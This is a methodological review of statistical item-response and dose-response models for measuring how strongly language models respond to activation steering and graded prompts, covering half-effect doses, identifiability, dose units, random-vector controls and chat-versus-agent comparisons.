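Two inputs can have the same half-effect dose but respond differently to other doses. An input that starts at log-odds of −4 and gains 4 per unit of dose reaches 50% at dose 1, and so does one that starts at −1 and gains 1. At dose 2, the first reaches 98% and the second 73%. A report should give the slope along with the half-effect dose.

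The half-effect dose is also in the units of the multiplier. In chat, Pinto estimated half-effect doses of about 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B. The dose scales differed enormously between the models, so this gap doesn't mean Gemma is hundreds of times harder to steer. Ratios within one model are easier to interpret. For example, Gemma's half-effect dose in a tool-using agent was 62% of its half-effect dose in chat.

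### A worked example from counts

Suppose an experimenter steers one model with one vector and runs two inputs 20 times at each of three doses.

| | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X, successes out of 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Input X, log-odds | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Input Y, successes out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Input Y, log-odds | −2.94 | −2.20 | −1.39 |

For three equally spaced doses, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is half the difference between the last value and the first. The slope is 2.2 for X and 0.78 for Y. The line for X starts at −2.2, so its half-effect dose is 2.2/2.2 = 1.0. The line for Y starts at about −2.96, so its half-effect dose is 2.96/0.78, or about 3.8.

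Both inputs look hard without steering, with success rates of 10% for X and 5% for Y, but they differ mainly in responsiveness. Since the model and the vector are the same, the ratio of the slopes is the ratio of the k values, and X is about 2.8 times as responsive as Y. Y's half-effect dose would be 1.3 if it kept its starting point but had X's slope, and 2.8 if it kept its slope but had X's starting point.

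The estimate for X is fairly reliable because the doses lie on both sides of it. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. The estimate of 3.8 for Y is unreliable, partly because it is based on only seven successes. With two successes without steering instead of one, it would be 5.8. The standard error of Y's slope is about 0.55, so the data do not rule out a slope of zero. They are compatible with any half-effect dose above about 2.2, or with no half-effect dose.

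More runs at the same doses would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not test the assumption that the straight line continues to a dose of 3.8. That is almost twice the highest dose tested, and the steered text may become incoherent or the effect may level off before then. We can therefore conclude only that Y did not reach 50% within the tested range.

Testing doses on both sides of the midpoint helps only if the curve between them has the assumed shape. In one of Pinto's experiments with an agent, the response rose to 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to about zero at dose 43, after the text had become incoherent. The program fitted a falling curve with a midpoint of 37.1, a dose that Pinto had not tested. Comparing the fitted midpoints implied that the agent needed 20 more units of dose than the chat model, but the doses at which the observed responses crossed 50% implied that it needed 3.6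 fewer. Pinto excluded the result. The study's rule was to fit a curve only with at least five doses that covered at least a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint.

### The statistical ancestors

Psychometricians have long applied item response models to dispositions and treatments as well as ability tests. In *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, Wilson and De Boeck analysed 316 people's answers about whether they would react with verbal aggression in various situations. They call the plain Rasch model descriptive because it gives each person and each item a number without explaining it. An explanatory model uses known properties of the people or items to account for some of the differences between them. In their data, each extra point on a trait-anger questionnaire raised the log-odds of an aggressive response by 0.057. A steering study could likewise use a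 model's size or training to explain θ, and the question's format to explain b.

The psychologist Gerhard Fischer had worked on the item side of this idea since 1973, and Fischer (1995), in *The Linear Logistic Test Model*, returned to it in a book on Rasch models. His model builds each difficulty from a few components:

bᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ·ηⱼ,

where ηⱼ is the difficulty of component j and qᵢⱼ is the number of times that item i requires it. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, describe Fischer's first application, a calculus test with 29 questions and eight components, such as the product rule. The difficulties calculated from the components had a correlation of 0.87 with those estimated separately for each question.

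Baghaei and Kubinger also explain that the model handles experimental conditions by treating the same question under two conditions as two "virtual" items, whose difficulties differ by the effect of the condition. For steering, an input at dose d becomes a virtual item with difficulty b − τ·d. This supplies the potency term, but the shift is the same for every input and every language model.

Fischer's *Linear Logistic Models for Change* (1995) reinterpreted the model as a way to measure the effects of treatments. *Measuring Change* (Rusch and Hatzinger, 2011) presents a version in which a person's change is the sum of each treatment's dosage times its effect, a general trend over time, and an interaction for each pair of treatments. This is the closest precedent for τ·d. The interaction is also useful for steering because it tests whether the effects of a prompt and a vector add in log-odds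 or interfere with each other.

Rusch and Hatzinger warn that items must have equal discrimination, because otherwise the analyst cannot separate discrimination from the treatment effect. In the two-parameter model, if steering only raises a language model's tendency, the log-odds become a(θ + s·τ·d − b), and they shift twice as far for an input with a = 2 as for one with a = 1. The responsiveness k then equals the discrimination a. A high k may therefore mean that the input is sensitive to any difference in tendency, whether steering or training produced it. Unsteered results from many models can help to check this, because the analyst can estimate a from them alone.

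Linacre's many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each additional factor in a test, such as the severity of the judge who marks an essay. A steering study that uses several language models as judges could include a term for each judge's severity. *Treatment Effects*, a rasch.org note, discusses a related model for 87 patients, of whom 37 received both medication and relaxation therapy and 50 received only medication. In this model, each therapy could change the difficulty of each item by a different amount.

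Gilbert and colleagues developed this last idea, treatment effects that differ by item. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) applies it to antidepressants, which may relieve some symptoms more than others. Researchers often handle such differences by grouping items into subscales, but they must choose the groups in advance and assume that the effect is constant within each group. An item response model can instead give item i the effect β + ζᵢ, where β is the average effect and ζᵢ is the item's departure from it. For one language model and one vector, this is the steering equation in different notation, with β = s·τ per unit of dose and k = 1 + ζᵢ/β. With several models, the steering equation also requires that an input twice as responsive as another in one model be twice as responsive in all of them.

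Ignoring variation in effects can bias the estimate of the average effect. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated a treatment with an average effect of 2 and estimated it with an item response model that assumed the same effect for everyone. When the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates became substantially biased. Responses to steering vary a great deal between inputs, so fixing every k at 1 could similarly bias the estimated average effect of steering.

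### What theory predicts about the dose

So far the dose has entered the equation linearly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of the curve for a simplified language model. In this model, each concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The network stores a free vector for every context and converts it into next-token probabilities with a single matrix. After training, these probabilities match the frequencies in the data exactly. Steering then adds a difference-in-means vector multiplied by the dose.

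Under these assumptions, steering at dose d multiplies the probability of each token by e^(d·M) and rescales the results to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability in the contexts used as positive examples minus its average in the negative ones. For any two tokens, such as "yes" and "no", the log-odds of one against the other are therefore exactly linear in d, with the same slope in every context.

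The simplified model also implies that a vector which favours "yes" does so whether or not "yes" is the answer that shows the concept. Tan and colleagues found traces of this bias in real models, but real models can also represent what "yes" means in a particular question, which the simplified model cannot.

For a concept with several tokens, the curve can bend. Suppose that "ecstatic" has an M 3 units above that of all the tokens outside the concept of joy, and "happy" has an M 1 unit above it. The formula then gives these probabilities for one context:

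| Dose | "Ecstatic" | "Happy" | All other tokens | Log-odds of joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | −2.2 |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 67% | −0.7 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 4.5 |

The log-odds of a joyful token rise by 1.5, then 2.4, then 2.9. A straight line through the first two points would predict a 69% chance of a joyful token at dose 2, but the true figure is 84%. The token "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely as the dose increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens rise and fall in this way, while the probability of the target concept as a whole always rises with the dose.

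Their general formula for the log-odds of the concept is r + ν(d). The first term, r, is the log-odds without steering, which corresponds to θ − b. The second, ν(d), replaces s·τ·k·d. Its slope at any dose is the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of all other tokens, with both averages weighted by the tokens' probabilities at that dose. This slope depends on the context, which gives a theoretical reason for k to vary between inputs. The slope cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest M, so the log-odds grow at most in proportion to the dose.

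The researchers also proved that steering always raises the model's error on its training data, measured by cross-entropy. For small doses, the increase is proportional to the square of the dose, so doubling the dose roughly doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the added error.

### Where real models depart from the theory

Real transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale the activations to a standard size. When the added vector is much larger than the original activations, only its direction matters after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output scores then approach a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. A straight line therefore stops fitting the scores once the added vector is large enough. Inputs whose scores start close to the limit change less, and an evaluator who fits straight lines over too wide a range of steering strengths may mistake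 this for low responsiveness.

The structure of the network gives some support to the linear approximation at moderate doses. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the last step from activations to token scores is roughly linear, so the scores after steering are close to the original scores plus a contribution from the vector alone. If the vector's direction favours tokens unrelated to the concept, the changes are unpredictable. In some cases the model represented the concept, but steering had an effect only at late layers.

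Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each dose, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but they call this prediction only "partially verified". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy.

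Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. One cause was that punctuation became the most likely next token over a range of doses. Another was scoring errors by the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of this false rise.

### Choosing the shape of the dose term

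The straight line has done well over limited ranges. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fitted the equation

logit P = β₀ + a·m + γ·N^(1−α),

where β₀ is the baseline, m is the steering multiplier and N is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. The vector and the examples each add their own push in log-odds. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for multipliers left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities across five personas. Setting the equation to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over, the counterpart of a half-effect dose, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values.

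This is good evidence that the relationship is linear on average, but the researchers fitted averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that individual inputs respond alike. The fit covered only multipliers between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond some magnitude, the behaviour stopped following the multiplier. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

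If the effect levels off, the evaluator can replace d with a saturating function such as

f(d) = d / (1 + d/D).

This is close to d for small doses and never exceeds D. An input whose half-effect dose is 3.8 under the straight-line model would need a dose of about 16 to reach 50% if D were 5 and the initial slope were the same. It would never reach 50% if D were 3.8 or less. These cases would be hard to tell apart using data from doses 0, 1 and 2, which is another reason to distrust the extrapolation for input Y.

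A four-parameter curve instead limits the probability itself:

P = c + (u − c)·σ(θ − b + s·τ·k·d).

The floor c allows for successes that occur by chance, and the ceiling u allows for failures that no dose removes, such as answers in an unreadable format. The curve's midpoint lies halfway between the floor and the ceiling, so a curve that runs from 30% to 80% has its midpoint at 55%. The midpoint dose and the half-effect dose are therefore different quantities, and the half-effect dose doesn't exist if the ceiling is below 50%.

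Pinto fitted four-parameter curves, then tested that choice by fitting five curve shapes to five combinations of model and intervention. The four-parameter logistic curve fit best in only one of the five combinations. The estimated difference between the chat and agent midpoints varied by up to a factor of three depending on the shape, but its direction was always the same. The direction of a shift in dose is therefore safer to report than its size. With only three doses, a straight line is the practical choice, because it has two parameters for each input and leaves one observation to check the fit.

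## Can difficulty, strength and susceptibility be told apart?

The steering equation, logit P = θ − b + s·τ·k·d, can fit a set of results perfectly and still leave some of its parameters undetermined. In *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, van der Linden and Barrett (2015) call two sets of parameter values observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability for every possible pattern of responses. A parameter is *identifiable* if no two of its values are observationally equivalent. More data from the same experiment reduce random error but can't separate observationally equivalent values, which requires a different experiment or an extra assumption.

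### Fixing the zero and the units

As in the Rasch model, adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the analyst sets the average b to zero.

The product s·τ·k leaves two more scales undetermined. A model with s = 2 under an intervention with τ = 3 gains 6 in log-odds per unit of dose on an input with k = 1, and so does a model with s = 3 under an intervention with τ = 2. The analyst can multiply every s by 1.5 and divide every τ by 1.5, or double every k and halve every τ, without changing the fit. Setting s = 1 for one reference model and the average k to 1 fixes both scales. Potency τ is then the gain in log-odds per unit of dose for the reference model on an average input, and a model with s = 2 gains twice as much as the reference model.

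Reversing the sign of every k and every τ also leaves the fit unchanged. Setting the average k to 1 fixes the sign as well, but when steering backfires on nearly half the inputs, the average k is close to zero and dividing by it makes all the other estimates unstable. It is safer to set the average of k² to 1 and choose the sign that makes τ positive for an intervention that clearly works.

Two laboratories can follow the same convention and still get different numbers for the same model. Suppose both set the average difficulty to zero, but the second laboratory's inputs are 1.5 harder on average. A model with θ = 2 in the first laboratory will have θ = 0.5 in the second. Van der Linden and Barrett show that analysts can convert one set of estimates into the other if the laboratories share some inputs or test-takers. If the shared inputs average 1 in the first laboratory and −0.5 in the second,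 adding 1.5 to the second laboratory's θ and b values puts them on the first laboratory's scale. Analysts convert susceptibility by multiplying instead of adding. If a shared model has s = 1 in the first laboratory and s = 0.5 in the second, the analyst doubles every s in the second and halves every τ.

### What a single dose leaves open

Constraints of this kind are harmless because they only set the scale's zero and unit. Testing at only one dose is a more serious problem. At dose 1 with τ = k = 1, the log-odds are θ + s − b, so the results determine only the sum θ + s. This is why the two models with the same 50% average in the earlier example were indistinguishable at that dose.

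An unsteered run separates the steering effect from the baseline, because subtracting its log-odds from the steered ones leaves only s·τ·k·d. Two different non-zero doses would also be enough if the log-odds changed linearly with dose, and a third dose tests whether they do. The test matters because the effect of steering can shrink at high doses. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the effect rose with the dose, peaked at a low or intermediate dose and then fell. A measurement at a single dose can't show whether that dose is below or above the peak.

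With graded prompts, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as no steering. A system prompt that specifies "no systematic preference" is itself an instruction, and the model may behave differently without a system prompt.

A single dose is sufficient in one case, when earlier tests on other models have already established b and k for inputs that differ in k. Suppose two inputs both have b = 0, but one has k = 1 and the other k = 2. If a new model has log-odds of 1 on the first and 3 on the second at dose 1, with τ = 1, the difference gives s = 2, so θ must be −1. This result relies on the inputs having the same b and k in the new model as in the old ones.

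### Prompts are crossed with models, but vectors are nested

An experimenter can give the same system prompt to every model. In the language of experimental design, prompts and models are *crossed*. Suppose that two prompts produce these gains in log-odds on an average input:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 6 |

Model B gains 1.5 times as much as model A from either prompt, so it is 1.5 times as susceptible. Both models gain twice as much from prompt 2 as from prompt 1, so prompt 2 is twice as strong. As with the Rasch model, the fourth cell tests the equation, which would fail if model B had gained only 4 from prompt 2.

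A steering vector, by contrast, exists inside one model. Its numbers refer to positions in that model's activations. Another model's activations may have a different length, and the same positions mean something else there. Vectors are therefore *nested* in models. If vector A raises model A's log-odds by 2 per unit of dose and vector B raises model B's by 3, then model B may be 1.5 times as susceptible, or vector B may be 1.5 times as potent. Testing more inputs, doses or repetitions can't separate these explanations, because the results depend only on the product of s and τ. Testing several vectors in each model shows how potent they are relative to each other within that model, but still doesn't allow a comparison between models.

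This problem is familiar in educational testing. *Nested facet designs*, from Winsteps' manual for a many-facet Rasch program, describes an exam with seven essay prompts in which each candidate answers only one. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be the better writer or may have had the easier prompt. To separate the two, the analyst can assume that the prompts are equally difficult, assume that the groups of candidates are equally able because prompts were assigned at random, or ask experts to match essays of the same quality across prompts.

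Without such an assumption, the program still prints a number for every candidate. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that these numbers are one of infinitely many equally good solutions, and that only measures within the same connected group are directly comparable. A program that fits the steering equation to nested vectors could likewise print a separate s and τ for each model. If the analyst puts prior distributions on the parameters, those priors will determine the split between s and τ, and the output may look ordinary.

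The problem is easier to avoid than to repair. According to *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, analysts who discover separate groups only after collecting the data can at best make them approximately comparable, by imposing constraints.

If all the models answer the same inputs, the analyst can still estimate θ, b and k with nested vectors, and the product s·τ is enough to predict how a particular vector will work in a particular model. Separating s from τ is necessary only for claims about the models themselves, such as the claim that larger models are harder to steer.

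One possible solution is to estimate s from prompts, which are crossed, and then divide it out of the results for vectors. This assumes that a model that follows prompts readily also responds readily to changes in its activations. That assumption needs evidence because prompts and vectors act on a model in very different ways.

### Crossing the recipe

Experimenters can't give the same vector to two models, but they can use the same recipe, meaning the same pairs of examples, formula and rule for choosing a layer. Potency is then a property of the recipe, and each recipe is used on every model. Susceptibility means how well a recipe works in a model. It includes the quality of the vector that the recipe produces there, so a low value may reflect a badly aimed vector rather than a model that is hard to steer.

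The recipe needs a rule for choosing the layer, because a fixed layer favours some models over others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models, using the same examples throughout. The best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they fixed the strength and steered at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, the shares of concepts that passed their steering test, from the smallest model to the largest, were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When they chose the layer and strength for each model on one set of concepts and tested on others, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The two sets of figures come from different selections of concepts,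 but the drop from the second model to the third was 63 percentage points with fixed settings and 21 with chosen ones.

A steering vector can also be translated from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral sentences through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then used the map to translate steering vectors. Across three models and two concepts, the translated vectors kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector. Translated vectors link the models, but the lost effect may come from the map. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts. An experimenter who treated the original and translated vectors as one intervention would count translation errors as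 low susceptibility.

### Dose as a fraction of the activations

Another approach is to put doses in a common unit and assume that equal doses give equal pushes. The *norm* of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Raj defines the relative dose as

η = ‖d·v‖ / r,

where v is the steering vector and r is the average norm of the unsteered activations at that layer. With η = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation vector. Susceptibility then means how far a model's log-odds move per unit of relative displacement.

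Wu and colleagues showed that raw multipliers can be misleading. In their Qwen3 models, a multiplier of 1 added a vector between 12% and 27% as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size. The same multiplier could therefore give a relative dose up to 2.25 times as large in one model as in another. With raw multipliers, a fixed layer and the probability of the first target token as the measure, steering seemed to work better in larger models. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend. With relative doses and a layer and strength selected for each model, the estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The data are therefore consistent with no effect of size, but also with a moderate increase.

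*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a dose set as a fraction of the activation's norm "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". This holds for the relative size of the change to the activation, but not for its effect on the model's output. Raj compared each steering vector with random vectors of the same norm. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones by 0.1. The relative dose was identical, so the difference came entirely from direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the length of the original difference in means is no better a guide to potency.

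The unit of dose can also be based on more than one norm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) measures dose in multiples of the difference between the class averages. The norm of this difference ranged from 33 to 59, while activation norms ranged from 244 to 391. In that model, using the activation norm as the unit would have made a dose of one about seven times larger and produced degenerate text. A smaller multiplier would fix this within one model, but the choice of unit still affects comparisons between models. In the Qwen3 models of Wu and colleagues, the ratio of the two norms varied by a factor of 2.25, so switching units could change one model's susceptibility relative to another's by the same factor. Fixing the unit in advance keeps researchers from choosing the one that gives more flattering results.

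Pinto tested whether dividing by the activation norm puts different models on a common scale. Across six combinations of model and steering goal, the largest half-effect dose in chat was 479 times the smallest. The division reduced this ratio to 21.7, still above the limit of 10 that Pinto had set in advance. Excluding Gemma-3-12B reduced it further to 2.7. Sadeghi and Becker also had to treat Gemma differently. They set their reference strength at 10% of the activation norm for Llama and Qwen but at 1% for Gemma, whose activations have a far larger norm.

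Even with a perfect unit, half-effect doses would differ between models that started at different distances from 50% or differed in susceptibility, so the spread doesn't show that the unit is wrong. A small spread wouldn't confirm the unit either. Results from nested vectors depend on s and τ only through their product, s·τ, so they can't test an assumption about τ alone.

### Matching interventions on their side effects

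An experimenter can equalise how much the added vectors disturb the model on unrelated text, instead of equalising their size. The usual measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over neutral prompts. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain what this matching achieves. For a small dose d of a vector v, the divergence κ and the change in the behaviour score are approximately

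κ ≈ ½·d²·vᵀFv and Δ ≈ d·vᵀg.

F is a matrix that describes how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's predictions, and g points in the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Solving the first formula for d and substituting it into the second gives

Δ ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv).

At a fixed κ, only the second factor differs between vectors. It is large when a vector points towards the behaviour and disturbs little else. Two vectors of equal norm can have different values of vᵀFv, so they may disturb the model to very different degrees.

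Susceptibility now means the change in behaviour per unit of disturbance, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose one unit of dose raises model A's log-odds by 4 with a divergence of 0.16, and model B's by 3 with a divergence of 0.04. Model A is more susceptible per unit of dose. But divergence grows with the square of the dose, so at a divergence of 0.04 model A gets only half a unit, and its log-odds rise by 2, compared with 3 for model B. Both rankings are valid, but a company that wants to steer a model without harming its other behaviour will care more about the ranking at equal divergence.

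Matching on KL divergence also has weaknesses. Sadeghi and Becker point out that interventions with equal divergence on neutral sentences may not disrupt the task itself equally. They also set the divergence limit separately for each model and concept, which suits their comparison of vectors within a model but would not put the models on a common scale. Luo and colleagues warn that matching divergence fixes a single operating point rather than a dose, and that the formula doesn't justify predictions for stronger steering.

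Raj matched on lost capability instead, choosing the strongest effect achievable without accuracy on three general benchmarks falling by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a similar rule with a limit on cross-entropy. These rules measure how far a model can be steered within the limit rather than the effect per unit of steering strength, so a model may score highly because it tolerates strong steering. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because under Raj's 3-point limit accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that the limit did not cover.

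### Random directions as a control

Some of a steering vector's effect may come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector's direction. Random vectors measure this part of the effect. They are also the nearest equivalent to assigning exam candidates at random, because an experimenter can draw them the same way in every model. If random vectors had the same average potency in every model, their effects would show how easily each model is disturbed.

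Published estimates of these effects differ. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy at one layer and found that random vectors with the same KL divergence had, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. Raj's random vectors, also matched on KL divergence in one of the tests, had effects near zero on average across four models. One likely reason is that Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour. If disturbance alone makes a model less sycophantic, it helps steering away from sycophancy and hinders steering towards it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel in the average.

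When the average effect of random vectors is near zero, dividing by it gives meaningless numbers, so it is better to subtract it. Susceptibility then means how much more the model responds to the concept's direction than to a random vector of the same size. The analyst should subtract in log-odds, and separately for each steering direction so that opposite effects don't cancel.

Instead of a random vector, experimenters often use a vector built from the real examples with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. This is a stricter control, but it can retain part of the concept. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of these vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector. Subtracting the effects of such vectors would remove some of the response that the experimenter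 wants to measure.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

The nesting problem disappears when an experimenter compares a model with itself. Pinto used vectors extracted from chat to steer models both in chat and in an agent, where the model alternated between written reasoning and calls to dummy tools. The model and the vector stayed the same, so their unknown units cancel in a ratio. The study covered eight combinations of six models and two goals (more refusals or fewer), with up to 200 requests per combination and a full range of doses in both settings.

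Earlier work had summarised such comparisons with the *gain ratio*, the effect of steering in the agent divided by its effect in chat at the same dose. A ratio above 1 suggested that the agent setting amplified steering, and a ratio below 1 suggested that the setting weakened it. The table shows the six combinations that met Pinto's criteria. Only five have a gain ratio, because Pinto added Gemma after fixing the list for the gain-ratio test.

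| Model and goal | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose in agent | Agent ÷ chat | Range of gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
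| Gemma-3-12B, more refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |

In all five scored combinations, the gain ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so the same model appeared to amplify or weaken steering depending on the dose. Similar gain ratios also occurred with opposite changes in the dose required. Llama at dose 9 and Qwen2.5-7B at dose 53 had ratios of 1.00 and 1.04, with overlapping intervals, but the agent needed a larger dose than chat in Llama and a smaller one in Qwen.

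Under the steering equation, this can happen even if susceptibility doesn't change. Suppose one unit of dose adds 1 to the log-odds in both settings, but the log-odds start at −2 in chat and −4 in the agent.

| Dose | Gain in chat | Gain in agent | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 points | 10 points | 0.27 |
| 4 | 76 points | 48 points | 0.63 |
| 8 | 88 points | 96 points | 1.10 |

At low doses the agent gains less because it starts further from 50%. At high doses it gains more, because it starts lower and both settings approach 100%.

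Pinto proposes comparing half-effect doses instead, which don't depend on a chosen operating point. The largest doses tested ranged from 13 in Llama to 4,096 in Gemma, so half-effect doses have to be compared as a ratio within each model. This method is better, but it doesn't isolate susceptibility either. In the hypothetical example, the half-effect dose doubles from 2 to 4 solely because the baseline tendency fell. Separating susceptibility from baseline tendency requires the slope of the curve in log-odds as well as its midpoint. If only the baseline had changed, the agent's curve would be the chat curve moved sideways by the same amount at every response level. Pinto rejected such a uniform shift in three of the five combinations, which suggests that the slope changed too, although averaging over inputs of different difficulty can also alter the slope.

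Smaller activations don't explain the shifts. Their norm was 9% to 14% lower in the agent than in chat, which made a given vector relatively larger in the agent. This would lower the half-effect dose in every model, but the dose rose in Llama.

There is little evidence that half-effect doses can increase as well as decrease. The only clear increase is in Llama, and its 95% interval includes zero when the analysis leaves out the highest doses, at which Pinto considered the comparison unreliable. The shift in Qwen2.5-3B is indistinguishable from zero. Pinto excluded two of the eight combinations, OLMo-2-7B with more refusals and Starling-7B with fewer, because at least one midpoint was so high that the real vector's results couldn't be reliably distinguished from those of random vectors. The inclusion rules also made increases harder to observe than decreases, so one increase among five clear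 shifts doesn't show that increases are rare.

The two settings differed in their prompts as well as their tools. The chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked, which could have changed the baseline tendency to refuse. Pinto designed but did not run an experiment that would have edited the agent's format while keeping the task information fixed. The study therefore shows that a vector's dose curve can change between chat and an agent, but not which feature of the agent setting changes it.

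## What has been found when such models were applied to steered systems?

No published study appears to have fitted the full steering equation to activation steering. The closest work is by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who applied an item response model to language models steered with prompts. They took each question's difficulty from a written rubric and estimated each model's tendency under each prompt, but did not separate the prompt's strength from the model's susceptibility.

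Studies of activation steering have used related statistical models for other parts of the steering equation. For example, Pinto's dose curves give each model a midpoint and a slope, but they pool the inputs, so they don't separate hard inputs from easy ones.

### Success inside an interval

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count an answer as a success if an unbiased agent would choose it. A model can then fail by having too much or too little of a tendency, so each question has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ instead of a single difficulty. One of their questions on risk aversion offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. The correct choice is the $500. The limits are −1 and +3, where negative numbers mean risk-seeking, so a mildly risk-seeking agent still takes the $500 but a strongly risk-seeking one gambles.

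The success curve is the product of a rising and a falling logistic function:

P = A·σ(a′(θ − b₁))·σ(a′(b₂ − θ)).

Without the corrections A and a′, the peak of the curve would depend on the width of the interval. With a slope of 1, it would be only 78% for the question above, although an agent in the middle of the interval should almost always succeed. The researchers therefore set

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)²,

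where a is the basic slope and r is half the width of the interval. The factor A raises the peak to exactly 1. The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at both limits. When a = 1, it is always between 50% and 57% there. For the question above, r = 2, a′ = 1.65 and A = 1.08, which gives these probabilities:

| Tendency θ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
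|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 4% | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% |

The right-hand side of this table is implausible. The $500 is certain and has the highest expected value, so no amount of risk aversion should make an agent reject it. The upper limit is +3 only because the rubric's scale ends there. An analyst who uses +3 in the formula will predict that an extremely risk-averse agent fails almost half the time. Setting the upper limit to infinity removes the error and turns the curve into the ordinary two-parameter model.

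Two limits are still better than one number for questions that are two-sided. Suppose a model has to choose the fuller of two pots, one red and one blue. If they hold $100 and $101, a slight preference for the wrong colour is enough to cause a mistake, but if they hold $100 and $200, it takes a strong one. The interval between the limits is very narrow for a question that requires perfect neutrality and infinitely wide for one where colour has no influence, yet both could have a midpoint of 0.

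### Intervals from a rubric

Item response models usually estimate difficulties from the answers of many test-takers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead wrote a rubric for each tendency, with a description and examples for every level from −3 to +3. They gave the rubric and one question at a time to GPT-4.1, with these instructions:

1. Identify the option that an unbiased agent would choose.
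2. Starting from 0, go down one level at a time and decide whether an agent at that level would choose this option more than half the time. The last level with a "yes" is the lower limit.
3. Go up from 0 in the same way to find the upper limit.

The four tendencies were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. About 350 multiple-choice questions tested each tendency, and they were made easy so that failures would reflect bias rather than lack of ability. Twelve models answered them without a system prompt and with each of the seven graded prompts, from −3 to +3.

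Since the annotator had already fixed the intervals, only θ had to be estimated. For each model under each prompt, the researchers chose the θ that made the observed successes and failures most probable. This method works even with a single model, which helps when few are available, but any systematic error in the intervals biases the estimate of θ.

### Did the models follow the graded prompts?

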